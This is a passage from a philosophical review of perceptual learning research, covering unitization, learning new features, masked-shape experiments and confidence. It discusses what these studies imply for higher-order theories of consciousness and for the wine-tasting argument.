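The opposite answer is that perceptual states are not the same thing as early sensory signals. Cells in the retina can follow a flicker too fast for anyone to see, so what a person perceives must depend on what later stages do with such signals, and the readout is part of that. What counts as readout also depends on which visual area is being read. *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* describes an influential version of the theory that places the reweighting in connections between lower and higher visual areas. A change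 in the connections from V1 to V4 would alter only the readout of V1, but it would also alter how V4 responds, and V4 is as much a part of the visual system as V1.

Rosenthal's theory of mental qualities favours this second answer, since training that shrinks a drinker's just-noticeable difference (JND) stretches his quality space, whichever connections the training changes. Without limits, though, this argument would imply that a better memory or a cleverer strategy can also stretch his quality space, because either can lower a measured JND.

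How widely a person can use a new distinction seems a better guide to whether her perception has changed than where in the brain the learning took place. Someone who has learned only to answer one question about one kind of display has probably just become better at making that decision. The vernier training seems to be such a case, since it did little to improve judgments of orientation. A Japanese speaker might instead learn to tell /r/ from /l/ in unfamiliar words, match the sounds across voices, and notice when a friend mispronounces one. Many different judgments could then draw on what she has learned, as they normally can with perceptual states. It would be strange to deny that her hearing has changed just because the cells nearest her ears respond as before. Whether the sounds also seem different to her is a further question.

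### Learning a wholly new feature

All the learners so far could already perceive the ingredients of what they learned to distinguish. Kanji are made of lines, and the Spanish speakers could see lines. The philosopher Gabriel Siegel, in *Can Basic Perceptual Features Be Learned?*, argues that people can also become sensitive to a basic feature that they could not perceive at all. (He is not the Susanna Siegel of the pine trees.)

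He calls a feature basic if the ability to perceive it does not depend on the ability to perceive other features, and if perceiving it does not consist in perceiving several simpler features at once. Squareness meets neither condition, because a visual system that lost its ability to represent right angles could no longer represent squares, and seeing a square consists in seeing lines and right angles together. He argues that being vertical is a basic feature.

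Siegel then imagines Susan, who grows up in a place where every line is slanted. Her visual cortex becomes tuned only to slanted lines, so she cannot perceive vertical or horizontal ones. When she moves to Manhattan, she is at first insensitive to the upright edges of the skyscrapers, but with time her cortex adjusts and she begins to see them as vertical.

Most of the evidence for the first half of this account comes from animals. In 1970 Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens that saw only horizontal or only vertical stripes for five hours a day, until they were five months old. Neurons in the kittens' visual cortex later responded to the orientation the kittens had seen and appeared not to respond to the other. Similar experiments on kittens and mice later found the same kind of shift, though some neurons in the mice still responded to the missing orientation. In people, severe uncorrected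 astigmatism can blur lines of one orientation, and people with it may continue to see those lines less sharply.

The second half, in which Susan recovers as an adult, is less secure. Siegel grants that no behavioural experiment confirms that the deprived animals could not perceive the missing orientation. For adult learning he relies partly on studies such as that of Schoups and colleagues, in which training adjusted neurons' tuning for orientations the animals could already see. Susan, however, has to gain a sensitivity she lacked, not improve one she had. Siegel's argument also requires the early visual cortex to remain changeable, so it weakens the more adult learning turns out to occur in the readout.

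Siegel holds that such learning would not count as differentiation, because Susan does not learn to distinguish new arrangements of features that she can already perceive. It would count under the encyclopedia's broader definition, because she comes to perceive a difference between vertical and slanted lines that she could not perceive before.

Susan's case is the hardest for the revelation reading of expertise, on which new concepts make people aware of qualities they already had. Before she moved, she had no visual quality of verticality for a concept to reveal, and learning the word "vertical" would not have given her one. A HOT theorist who holds the mixed view can accept this. By contrast, nothing in Siegel's evidence suggests that wine tasters acquire a new basic taste.

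## Unitization: perceiving several parts as one

Unitization is learning to perceive as one unit what one used to perceive as several parts. A child who has just learned the alphabet reads "cat" letter by letter, while a fluent reader takes in the whole word at a glance. The child can already tell the letters apart, so she doesn't need to learn a finer distinction. Hendrickson (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentiation and Unitization on the Perceptual Features Learned*, calls unitization the opposite of differentiation and says that the perceptual system processes the unit as a single new feature rather than as a combination of features.

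Stimulus imprinting also produces a detector for a whole pattern, but the person doesn't need to have perceived the parts separately first. It takes a few presentations rather than the many that unitization takes, though Hendrickson is unsure whether the two are fundamentally different processes.

In a 1997 experiment by Philippe Schyns and Luc Rodet, two groups learned to recognise the same three categories of grey, cell-like blobs, but in different orders. Blobs in one category contained a dark part X, those in another a dark part Y, and those in the third both parts side by side. Everyone then saw a blob in which X and Y were apart. People who had learned the single parts first put it in the XY category 88 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those who had started with the pair. Those who started with the pair had probably imprinted it as one shape, which the separated parts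 did not match.

Chunking groups things in memory and need not change how they are perceived. Someone can read the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0 and 1 one by one and remember them as the years 1945 and 2001. The best-known examples of chunking come from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the board. A master replaced far more pieces than a beginner, but lost almost all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon inferred that the master stored familiar groups, such as a castled king with its rook and pawns, as single chunks. Wenger and Rhoten (2020) write in *Perceptual Learning Produces Perceptual Objects* that Chase and Simon thought players acquired these chunks through perceptual learning. A memory test cannot establish this, because the master might see the pieces separately, just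 as the beginner does, and group them only while memorising them.

### A test based on speed

Fast recognition does not prove that someone perceives a unit, since practice could also make him quicker at checking the parts. But if he detects the parts separately, he cannot confirm the whole until he has detected the slowest of them. For any time t,

P(whole confirmed by t) ≤ the smallest P(part detected by t)

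If he checks all the parts at once and their detection times are independent, the chance is lower still:

P(whole confirmed by t) = P(part 1 detected by t) × P(part 2 detected by t) × …

Suppose a pattern has five parts and an observer detects each part within 400 milliseconds on 80 per cent of trials. If the detection times are independent, he should detect all five within 400 milliseconds on 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of trials. If he does so on 60 per cent, the times are not independent, but he may still be detecting the parts separately. He may, for example, be more alert on some trials and therefore detect every part faster. Alertness could not raise the figure above 80 per cent, however. A higher figure would mean that detecting some parts helps him detect others, or that he detects the pattern as a unit.

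### Twenty hours with a doodle

In *Unitization during Category Learning*, Goldstone (2000) compared how fast people categorized drawings with how fast they could have done so by detecting each part separately and independently. Each drawing had five connected line segments and a curve joining the ends, like the outline of half an eggshell. In one task, Category 1 contained a single drawing, and Category 2 contained five near copies, each with a different segment of that drawing replaced, so people had to take all five segments into account. In the comparison task, one segment was enough to identify the category.

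People who needed all five segments were slower at first but improved much more. By the end they were faster than independent detection of the segments would predict. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Goldstone says this took 20 hours of practice. He compares the learned unit to a photograph, which costs no more to develop if it shows a crowd instead of one person.

The prediction needs a correction because each response time includes a key press, and people press the key only once however many segments they check. Counting the key press five times would make the predicted responses too slow, and the learners would look faster than they were. Goldstone used the Fourier transform to separate the components of the response times.

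Learners could also have saved time by skipping a segment. A learner who always ignored the same segment would still be right 90 per cent of the time, because the Category 1 drawing appeared as often as the five near misses put together. In the earlier example, this learner would confirm the pattern within 400 milliseconds on 41 per cent of trials instead of 33. The result therefore depends on learners being very accurate, which Goldstone says they were.

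*Perceptual Unitization in Part-Whole Judgments* (Hendrickson and Goldstone, 2009) describes further experiments from the 2000 study that make it unlikely that people had only become better at checking parts. Evidence of unitization disappeared when the order of the segments varied at random, although people could have practised checking them just as well. The evidence remained when gaps or irrelevant segments separated the important ones, and patterns with more segments took more training.

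The speed result does not prove that the brain has built a single detector for the drawing. Separate detectors might add their evidence to one running total, which would reach the level needed for a decision before every segment had been confirmed. Hendrickson regards this pooling as consistent with a learned unit. It would at least mean that people no longer judge each part separately.

A visual search experiment by Richard Shiffrin and Nancy Lightfoot (1997) supports the idea that people come to rely on the whole. Each shape had three line segments inside a rectangle and shared each of them with at least one other shape. Over 50 sessions people became much faster at finding the target, but they returned to their starting speed with new shapes made from the same segments. The experimenters also regrouped the familiar shapes so that a single segment was enough to identify the target. People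 searched no faster than when they needed all three, so they were apparently looking for whole shapes.

### When the expected units did not appear

Hendrickson and Goldstone tried to detect units by measuring accuracy. Forty-seven students learned to sort outlines made of three segments. An outline belonged to Category 1 if it contained segments A and B or segments D and E, and to Category 2 if it contained A and E or D and B. The third segment did not affect the category.

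A readout that only adds up weighted evidence from each segment, as in the model by Petrov and colleagues, cannot learn these categories. Suppose it answers "Category 1" when the total exceeds some threshold θ, and write *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* for the weights. Category 1 requires *a* + *b* > θ and *d* + *e* > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Category 2 requires *a* + *e* < θ and *d* + *b* < θ, so the same four weights must also add up to less than 2θ, which is impossible. The learner needs something that responds to combinations of segments, but this could be a rule held in mind rather than a perceptual unit.

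After training, the students saw a whole outline, then a part, and said whether the part matched. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.36 for parts with two segments and 1.23 for parts with one. If they had compared segments one by one, two-segment parts should have been harder, because there were two chances to make a mistake. Hendrickson and Goldstone conclude that the students had learned pairs as units. Their theory also predicts a greater advantage for pairs when both segments had mattered for the categories, but the difference was not significant. Hendrickson later found that people who had learned no categories were also more accurate when they could see more segments of a similar outline, so larger parts may simply be easier to compare.

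Hendrickson's dissertation tested whether learning different categories would lead people to form different units from the same outlines, which now had four segments. Three segments mattered only in combination in one kind of training, which should have encouraged people to learn them as a unit, while each of the three mattered on its own in the other. Hour-long experiments produced little learning that carried over to judgments about parts. People were right 51 per cent of the time after learning the combinations, 54 per cent after learning the single segments, and 58 per cent with no category training at all.

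Hendrickson then gave 12 people seven one-hour sessions, with two hours on each kind of training. Their accuracy at matching parts rose from 69 to 78 and then to 84 per cent. But they scored 86 per cent on three-segment parts after either kind of training. On single segments, they scored 78 per cent after learning the combinations and 80 per cent after learning the segments separately, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hendrickson found no strong evidence that the two kinds of training produced different perceptual features, and attributed the most reliable difference to attention.

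This failure does not directly contradict the 2000 result, because Hendrickson's participants had a tenth as much training on the combinations and had to learn two of them for the same category. He also measured accuracy, whereas a unit might mainly make people faster. The case for learned units therefore depends heavily on experiments that measure speed after long practice.

### Is a unit just a concept?

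Learned units often match categories, so a "unit" might seem to be only a concept that someone applies quickly. Goldstone's learners acquired a unit for the drawing they had learned to call Category 1. In a 1994 experiment by Pevtzow and Goldstone, people who sorted the same figures in different ways became quicker at finding the groups of lines that mattered for their own categories.

Chess seems to fit this argument even better. A bishop and the knight it attacks may stand at opposite ends of a diagonal, and someone who didn't know the rules would have little reason to group them. If a chess master does perceive units, they reflect what the pieces can do. Burnston discusses a related view that perception becomes able to represent certain kinds of objects only through interaction with cognition.

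The usual reply is that units can form through exposure, before the learner knows what they are. József Fiser and Richard Aslin (2001) showed adults displays in which some shapes regularly appeared together, and gave them no task. The adults later rated those combinations as more familiar than others. Nine-month-old infants also preferred to look at shapes that had appeared together, and they can hardly have started with a concept of an arbitrary arrangement.

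These experiments show that people learn which shapes go together, but not that they perceive the shapes as one. Remembering that the shapes go together would also affect familiarity and looking time. Goldstone's speed test is better evidence of a unit, but he was teaching his learners a category. A stronger reply would come from an experiment that gave people long exposure without teaching them categories and then measured their speed.

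Even without such an experiment, there is a good reason to distinguish units from concepts: people can have a concept before they can perceive its parts as one. A beginner can learn what a castled king is in a minute, and can then find one by checking the squares. A child who spells out "cat" has the concept of a cat and knows how to write the word, but does not yet read it at a glance. However quickly learners apply a concept, if they must identify each part separately, they cannot apply it until they have identified the last one. If an expert recognizes the whole sooner than that, something has changed in how the expert processes the parts before applying the concept.

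Concepts could still help cause the change. In CPLUS, a computer model that Goldstone helped develop, a layer of detectors lies between the picture and the category. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, the model learns its detectors and their links to the categories at the same time, so the categories influence which detectors it builds. Another model that Hendrickson reviews, the Bayesian chunk learner, uses no category labels and groups parts that occur together. People may be able to learn units in both ways.

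For higher-order thought theory, what a concept is about matters more than whether the unit is a concept. The concept of a castled king, like the concept of burgundy, applies to something in the world, so if it became part of how the player perceives the board, the change would be first-order.

### What happens to the parts

A learned unit can make its parts harder to notice. In 1976 Alice Healy asked people to mark every *t* in a passage, and they were especially likely to miss the one in "the". Faces produce a similar effect. Andrew Young and colleagues (1987) joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. People took longer to name the top half when the halves were aligned than when they were offset.

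But a familiar whole can also help people perceive its parts. Gerald Reicher (1969) briefly showed people either a word or a single letter, then asked which of two letters had appeared in a particular position. They did better when the letter had been part of a word. Hendrickson cites a study in which fingerprint examiners were much better with complete prints than with fragments, while novices were poor at both. The examiners' difficulty with fragments is therefore not evidence that they have lost an ability.

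Brain imaging gives another reason to doubt that a unit must replace its parts. Liang and Erez (2020) measured brain activity that represented a combination of features beyond the individual features. After training, this activity grew stronger in the posterior part of the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects. The activity patterns for individual features also became more distinct.

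On the first-order account, unitization may make people worse at discriminating the parts, but it doesn't have to. If the unit replaces the perceptual states that represented the parts, discrimination should get worse, even in a forced choice. If the brain adds the unit and keeps those states, discrimination need not get worse. A purely higher-order change should not affect forced-choice discrimination.

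A HOT theorist can still explain the missed *t* by saying that the reader's visual states may register the letter while he is aware only of seeing "the". His awareness of the parts would then have become coarser, whereas in Rosenthal's wine example new concepts make awareness finer. Attention is a simpler explanation, since fluent readers often skip short, common words.

Researchers could test these explanations on people learning a new script. Before and after becoming fluent, the learners would get a hint about where to look, briefly see a written word, and choose which of two letters it had contained. If they got worse despite the hint, their perception of the letters would probably have deteriorated. If they did as well as before but kept missing letters while reading, attention or awareness would be the better explanation. Reicher's result makes a deterioration seem unlikely for written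 words, but he compared words with single letters and did not test the same readers before and after they became fluent.

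## Whether better discrimination changes appearance and awareness

Most training experiments measure how accurately or quickly people answer. But the two samples in a forced-choice test may still taste the same to a taster who has learned to pass it. To find out whether training also changes experience, experimenters have to ask people how things look or taste to them, and every way of asking has problems.

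### Ways of asking how things look

An experimenter can measure appearance by asking for an estimate, such as having people turn a line until it points the way some dots seemed to move. In a matching task, people adjust one stimulus until it looks the same as another, as Raffman's viewers did with their coloured disc. Both methods depend on memory and on how the adjustable object looks. Suppose that dots drifting 4 degrees above the horizontal look steeper than that to someone. If a line at 4 degrees looks equally steep to him, he will set the line to 4 degrees, and the experimenter will not detect the distortion because his answer is accurate.

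Researchers usually measure awareness with visibility ratings, and many use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from no experience through a brief glimpse and an almost clear experience to a clear one. Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, review problems with such ratings. A masked shape may seem to move, rotate or expand, which a single scale of clarity cannot record. People may also report a hunch, or their confidence, instead of what they saw. In some experiments, the extra work of rating each display eliminated the effect a masked stimulus otherwise had on responses to the next stimulus.

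Forced-choice tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss an experience that does not help with the answer. Kiefer and Kammer describe a study of 17 patients with damage to the visual cortex, four of whom could not identify objects in their blind area but gave different ratings on trials with and without an object. More often, awareness seems to lag behind performance. Sandberg and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with masked shapes and found that ratings of awareness began to rise at longer display times than accuracy did. A HOT theorist would welcome such a lag, since it suggests that a first-order state can guide answers before the person is aware of it. But *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* reports no lag in a later experiment, and attributes this partly to a task in which unconscious response tendencies had less influence on accuracy.

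Confidence ratings and bets are more about the answer than the stimulus. A drinker who has worked out his host's pouring habits can be sure what is in a glass he has barely tasted, while another may taste a drink vividly and have no confidence in the name he gives it.

Even without training, people can discriminate two displays equally well but experience them differently. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* describes an experiment by Lau and Passingham in which people identified masked shapes equally accurately in different conditions but gave "seen" responses at different rates. In a study by Sackur, people discriminated the shapes equally well in two kinds of masked display, but their similarity judgments implied that the displays looked different. So after training, either d′ or experience could change without the other.

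### Motion that looks too steep

Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, measured discrimination and appearance before and after training. Twenty-one people watched dots for a fifth of a second. Some dots drifted to the right together, at 2, 4 or 8 degrees above or below the horizontal, while the rest moved at random. In the discrimination task, people said whether the common drift was upward or downward. In the estimation task, they turned a line to show the drift's direction.

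Seven people then practised discrimination for three days, seven practised estimation, and seven did not practise. The practice sessions used only the 4-degree drifts, with 720 trials a day. Nobody got feedback on their answers, because it might have changed what people reported without changing how the dots looked. On the fifth day, everyone took both tests again.

Both trained groups became more accurate at telling upward from downward drift, but the untrained group did not. The trained groups also coped with more random motion. Before practice, they needed about 48 per cent of the dots to drift together to be right three times out of four. Afterwards they needed about 34 per cent. The untrained group's figure fell only slightly, from 47.3 to 44.9 per cent. Practice at estimating directions improved discrimination about as much as practice at discrimination itself.

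The estimates did not become more accurate. Before training, nearly horizontal drift looked too steep, so someone might set the line to 12 degrees for a drift of 4. Some estimates fell on the wrong side of the horizontal. After training, fewer did, but estimates on the right side came no closer to the true direction in 13 of the 14 trained people. In seven of the 14, they moved significantly farther away.

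It is less certain that training made the distortion worse. The untrained group's estimates also drifted away from the horizontal, and the difference between the trained and untrained groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Szpiro and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which practice at estimation increased the distortion, both in people's estimates and in their smooth eye movements, which do not depend on how a line looks.

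To explain how discrimination could improve while the distortion remained, Szpiro and colleagues built a model of the observer.

1. Neurons that prefer different directions respond to the dots. More of them prefer directions near the horizontal, which are common in natural surroundings.
2. Later stages interpret the responses as if the preferred directions were evenly spaced, which exaggerates small departures from the horizontal.
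3. The observer decides whether the drift is upward or downward, according to which side of the horizontal has more of the evidence.
4. In the discrimination task, the observer reports this decision. In the estimation task, the observer ignores the evidence on the other side and reports the average of the rest.
5. Training makes the neurons that respond to the practised directions respond more strongly, so the evidence becomes more precise.

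Suppose the evidence on one trial is spread evenly between −4 and 12 degrees. Its average is 4 degrees, the true direction. But an observer who has decided that the drift is upward averages only the part between 0 and 12, and reports 6 degrees. By itself, this step predicts that training should reduce the distortion. If practice narrowed the evidence to between 0 and 8 degrees, the estimate would fall to 4. The model's uneven spread of neurons counteracts this effect. With stronger responses, less of the evidence lies close to the horizontal, and the estimates move outwards.

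The model accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in discrimination accuracy and 44 per cent of the variation in average estimates. A version in which training shifted the neurons' preferred directions did nearly as well, and Szpiro and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data which version is correct. In both versions, the learning occurs in sensory neurons, so their success is not evidence against readout accounts.

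The experiment is a problem for the view that practice simply makes perception more accurate and that experience follows, since a 4-degree drift should then have come to look more like 4 degrees. First-order theorists can reply that their account predicts finer differences, not greater accuracy. If the upward and downward drifts looked 12 degrees above and below the horizontal before training and 15 degrees afterwards, they would then look 30 degrees apart instead of 24. Each would look less like its true direction, but the two would be easier to tell apart. Szpiro and colleagues point out that learning to sort things into categories similarly makes things on opposite sides of the boundary look more different.

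This is a good reply, and it also fits Rosenthal's quality space, which represents how far apart stimuli are, not whether each looks as it should. But the reply depends on the distortion having grown, and the comparison with the untrained group leaves that in doubt. The experiment also didn't test whether people could tell a 4-degree drift from an 8-degree one, so the stretching may occur only across the horizontal.

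A first-order theorist could also question whether the estimates measured appearance. The decision in step 3 may come after perception, as Szpiro and colleagues allow. People might have seen the drift correctly and then moved the line away from the horizontal to match their judgment of "upward". They may also have worked out that the drift was never exactly horizontal, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the earlier experiment, which included horizontal drifts, still gave estimates of about 9 degrees for a drift of 3 degrees.

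Since discrimination improved, a purely higher-order change cannot explain these results. But the results fit both the first-order account and the mixed view. A HOT theorist can say that after training, people's states distinguished the drifts better, but their thoughts still represented the drifts as too steep.

### Learning to see a masked shape

Experiments with masked shapes are closer to the case of the drinker who guesses correctly but notices no difference. The experimenter flashes a shape, then a mask that fits closely around its outline. At some delays between the two, people cannot say which shape it was. In *Sensitivity and perceptual awareness increase with practice in metacontrast masking*, Schwiedrzik, Singer and Melloni (2009) asked whether people can learn to see such shapes. Schwiedrzik's doctoral thesis (2011) reports this experiment in full, along with a larger one that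 followed it.

In the first experiment, eight people had to tell a square from a diamond that appeared for a hundredth of a second. Each person trained at the delay that had brought their d′ to about zero. After 3,000 trials with feedback over five days, their average d′ at that delay was about 1.2. They also rated the shapes as more visible. Among correct answers, the share they rated "invisible" fell by 20 percentage points and the share they rated "clearly visible" rose by 26. Four of the eight came back five to ten months later and still discriminated better than before training.

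These results fit the first-order account, which predicts that discrimination and appearance improve together. They also fit a mixed view on which both the visual states and people's awareness of them improved. Some of the change in ratings may have come from a change in how people used the rating scale, because they also gave somewhat higher ratings when they were wrong, though this increase fell just short of significance.

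The second experiment tried to separate awareness from discrimination. Twenty-two people trained on shapes in the upper left of the visual field, and the experimenters then moved the shapes to the lower left. At the trained place, d′ had risen by about 0.5 on average across all delays. At the new place, it was 0.07 above its level before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But at the four shortest delays, people called the shape clear more often than before training at both places, on 16 per cent more of the trials at the trained place and 8 per cent more at the new one.

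Schwiedrzik's result resembles the pattern of a purely higher-order change, in which the wine would come to taste more distinct to a drinker whose forced-choice score had not changed. He concludes that discrimination and awareness depend on different parts of the brain. The loss of d′ at the new place suggests that discrimination depends on visual areas up to V4, whose neurons respond to limited parts of the visual field. For awareness, he suggests the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, where neurons respond to much larger parts of it.

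The same pattern could appear if people had only become readier to call a shape clear. Schwiedrzik rejects this because people still gave higher ratings when they were right than when they were wrong. He thinks that difference would have disappeared if people had simply started giving high ratings whether they were right or wrong. But a laxer standard need not erase it. The earlier taster with a d′ of 1 felt confident about 45 per cent of her right answers and 22 per cent of her wrong ones. If a signal half as far from the midpoint is enough to make her confident, those figures rise to 72 and 51 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks only from 23 points to 21.

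The ratings at the new place look very much like this. On the four-point scale, the gap between ratings for right and wrong answers was 0.37 before training and 0.34 at the new place. Schwiedrzik also calculated how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance, and found 0.59 before training, 0.63 after it, and 0.59 at the new place. So the ratings became more informative when d′ rose and less informative when it fell back, while their general level stayed high. Another difficulty is that nobody tested the new place before training, so the shapes may have looked clearer there from the start.

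If the ratings changed because people adopted a laxer standard, most theorists would say that only their responses had changed, while Rosenthal could say that their experience had changed. The experiment cannot show who is right, because the two sides would interpret the same ratings differently.

Schwiedrzik also found that in the first training session, people answered correctly on 57 per cent of the trials where they rated the shape as invisible, significantly better than chance. In later sessions, they did no better than chance on such trials. A HOT theorist could say that people began by using information they were unaware of and later became aware of it. But people also rated fewer trials as invisible as training went on. If the trials with the strongest signals stopped being rated invisible first, the remaining ones would have been the hardest, and accuracy on them would have dropped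 even if nothing else had changed.

Schwiedrzik discusses a higher-order theory by Hakwan Lau, in which the brain has to learn what its own signals are like when a stimulus is present and when there is only noise. On this theory, training can improve discrimination, awareness or both, depending on whether the brain's picture of its signals keeps up as the signals change. The theory can therefore accommodate the results at both places, but it would also have accommodated the opposite results.

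### Seeing more or using what one saw

When d′ and visibility ratings rise together, people may have learned to see the shape, or they may have learned to use something they could already see. In both of Schwiedrzik's experiments, the diamond was about 50% wider than the square, so a faint flicker at the outer edge would help distinguish them. Someone who learned to rely on that flicker could answer correctly without seeing a diamond.

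Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility about their results in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*. Six people tried to say which way a masked arrow had pointed. In the first session, with little practice, the group did no better than chance when the mask followed very quickly. In later sessions, after careful instruction and practice, the group beat chance at every delay, though only barely at the two shortest.

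Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to notice where the arrow's dark area was concentrated, since an arrow pointing right has more of its area on the right. They cite an earlier study in which people who did badly with masked shapes reported seeing motion and afterimages about as often as people who did well, so the poor performers had these clues but failed to use them. Schwiedrzik's participants, however, gave better answers and also reported clearer shapes. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues think it is still difficult to decide between the two explanations. They are also not sure that practice caused the improvement, because some of their participants could discriminate the arrows at longer delays in the first session.

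People may also differ in what they learn. In *Individual differences in metacontrast masking are enhanced by perceptual learning*, Albrecht, Klapötke and Mattler gave everyone the same training with masked shapes and found that it increased the differences between two types of observer. An average for the whole group could therefore hide the difference between a person who learned to see the shape and one who learned to use a flicker.

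An experimenter could check by removing the clue after training, either by shrinking the diamond to the width of the square or by spreading the arrow's dark area evenly between the two sides. People who had relied on the clue should fall back towards chance, while people who had come to see the shape should do nearly as well as before. The experimenter could also tell untrained people about the clue. If they matched the trained group at once, the training had probably taught people mostly what to look for.

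Learning a clue can change more than a person's responses. Someone who decides to answer "diamond" whenever he sees a flicker has learned a strategy. But if his attention starts going to the outer edge automatically, he has undergone attentional weighting, and the edge may look more prominent than it did before. He doesn't need a new concept of his own visual states in either case.

### Confidence and higher-order thoughts

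Researchers sometimes treat confidence as a sign of what people are aware of in their own minds, so a study of confidence during training might seem to test HOT theory. Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016), in *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, had 30 people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting up, down, left or right. After each answer, people bet 1 or 10 points that they were right, and a running score showed them whether they had won. They completed three blocks of 220 trials in a day. (The experimenters also passed a weak alternating current through people's heads, which made no detectable difference.)

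In the first block, people needed 21.6 per cent of the dots to drift together to reach the accuracy the experimenters set as the threshold. By the third block, they needed 15.5 per cent. The corresponding threshold for confident bets fell from 26.2 to 17.9 per cent. But metacognitive sensitivity, measured from the bets, did not change significantly. It was 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81 in the three blocks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

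This may not count against the first-order account, on which metacognitive sensitivity should rise with d′, or favor the mixed view, on which awareness can lag behind, because the design made a large rise unlikely. On half of the trials, a computer adjusted the number of drifting dots, making the displays harder as people improved, to keep each person's score about the same. There was no reason to expect people's bets to become more informative on these trials. On the other trials, the proportion of drifting dots came from a fixed set, so better discrimination should have raised metacognitive sensitivity. One would therefore expect roughly a small overall rise, which the experiment may have been too small to detect.

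The result would not settle the dispute about HOT theory even with a better design. Confidence is a judgment that an answer is correct. A higher-order thought, such as the thought that one is seeing dots drift to the left, need not include a judgment about whether they really did. Someone can have that thought and still doubt the answer, because he knows how easily random dots mislead people. So HOT theory can be true even if metacognitive sensitivity never improves. The rise in confidence doesn't support the theory either. If training strengthens the signal from the dots and people keep betting by the same standard, they will place more high bets without gaining any finer awareness of their perceptual states.

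Zizlsperger and colleagues also asked whether confidence guides learning. After controlling for initial accuracy, they found that neither initial confidence nor initial metacognitive sensitivity predicted how much a person would improve. This fits the first-order claim that perceptual learning does not depend on awareness of one's own states. The evidence is limited, though, because people could see from their score after every bet whether they had been right, so they had little need to judge that for themselves.

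### Changing awareness without changing discrimination

The most useful experiment for HOT theory would train people's awareness while their ability to discriminate stayed the same. Two studies show at least that practice and recent experience can affect subjective reports and accuracy to different degrees.

In *Perceptual learning effect on decision and confidence thresholds*, Solovey, Shalom and colleagues (2016) trained seven people to find a triangle of one orientation among triangles of other orientations. Before and after training, the participants also did two other tasks with triangles. In one, a mask surrounded the triangle. In the other, the triangle appeared in a rapid stream of shapes soon after a different target, when people often miss things because their attention is still on the first target. After training, confidence rose in the rapid-stream task but not in the masking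 task.

If confidence only reflected a stronger signal from the practised triangle, we might expect it to rise in both tasks. Solovey and colleagues infer from their models that training also changed the standards people used for deciding and for feeling confident. Most theorists would call this a response change. Only six people did the rapid-stream task, so the difference between the tasks could also be due to who took part.

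*Mixture of easy trials enables transient and sustained perceptual improvements* compares the lasting improvement from practice with the brief improvement from having just seen an easy version of the display. Practice and easy trials improved accuracy by similar amounts, but easy trials raised subjective ratings five times as much. People's gains from one did not predict their gains from the other. An easy trial shows people what to look for, so it may make the next, harder display look clearer, or it may just convince them that there is something to see. Either way, reported experience can rise a lot while accuracy rises modestly, and this can happen too quickly for people to have learned a new concept.

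To train awareness by itself, an experimenter could keep adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was right three times out of four. One group would hear after each trial whether their answer was right, and another would also hear whether their confidence had been justified. If only the second group's metacognitive sensitivity rose, the confidence feedback would have improved people's knowledge of their own performance without improving discrimination. They might have learned to judge their performance from features of the display, such as having few dots, so the experimenter would also have to test them on unfamiliar displays.

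Even a positive result on that test would only be evidence about how participants judge their answers. It would support the revelation reading of the wine-tasting argument only if the second group also changed how they matched the stimuli or judged their similarity, the first group did not, and both groups' forced-choice scores stayed level.

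## Whether names and concepts add anything to practice

Students in wine courses taste wine and learn vocabulary in the same lesson. To test whether the concepts have the effect the wine-tasting argument attributes to them, an experimenter has to provide the tasting and the vocabulary separately.

### Four groups of drinkers

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 novices to four groups. For a month, one group tastes 40 wines and learns to apply concepts such as tannic and oaky to them. Another tastes the same wines in the same amounts and picks the odd one out of three glasses, which holds their attention without giving them anything to name. A third group drinks no wine but learns the concepts from descriptions and other samples, such as strong cold tea for tannin. The fourth group does nothing.

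Everyone then takes a forced-choice test with wines that are new to them, and also matches the wines or judges their similarity.

| Group | If concepts reveal tastes people already had | If practice changes the tastes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wine and concepts** | Wines taste more distinct; forced choice no better | Wines taste more distinct; forced choice improves |
| **Wine only** | No change, unless people form concepts of their own | Much the same as with wine and concepts |
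| **Concepts only** | Wines taste more distinct; forced choice no better | No change |
| **Neither** | No change | No change |

Concepts might also make practice more effective. Suppose people get 60 per cent of the forced choices right with neither wine nor concepts, 62 per cent with concepts only, 70 per cent with wine only and 80 per cent with both. The concepts then add 2 points without the wine and 10 points with it. The natural explanation would be that people used the concepts to work out what to attend to as they drank, much as Siegel's woodcutter might use a foreman's advice, and that change would still be first-order.

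The studies that come closest to this experiment lack at least one of the groups, and several of them measure memory instead of discrimination.

### Remembering wines without naming them

Wine reviews are more informative than sceptics suppose. Croijmans (2018) used about 70,000 of them to train a computer model that could reliably predict a wine's colour and grape from the reviewer's words. But experts could have an informative vocabulary without relying on it when they smell a wine. Croijmans tested whether they rely on it in two memory experiments, published with colleagues in 2021.

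The first study compared 24 wine professionals, such as sommeliers and producers, with 24 novices. Everyone smelled 24 samples for three seconds each. A third were wines, a third were aromas found in wine, such as cherry and cork, and a third were everyday smells, such as peanut butter. Half the people in each group named every sample aloud, and the other half kept silent. Ten minutes later, everyone smelled the samples again, mixed with 24 new ones, and said which ones they had smelled in the first round.

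The experts recognised the wines better than the novices did, but naming the wines gave them no further advantage. The experts who named more wines correctly did not remember more of them.

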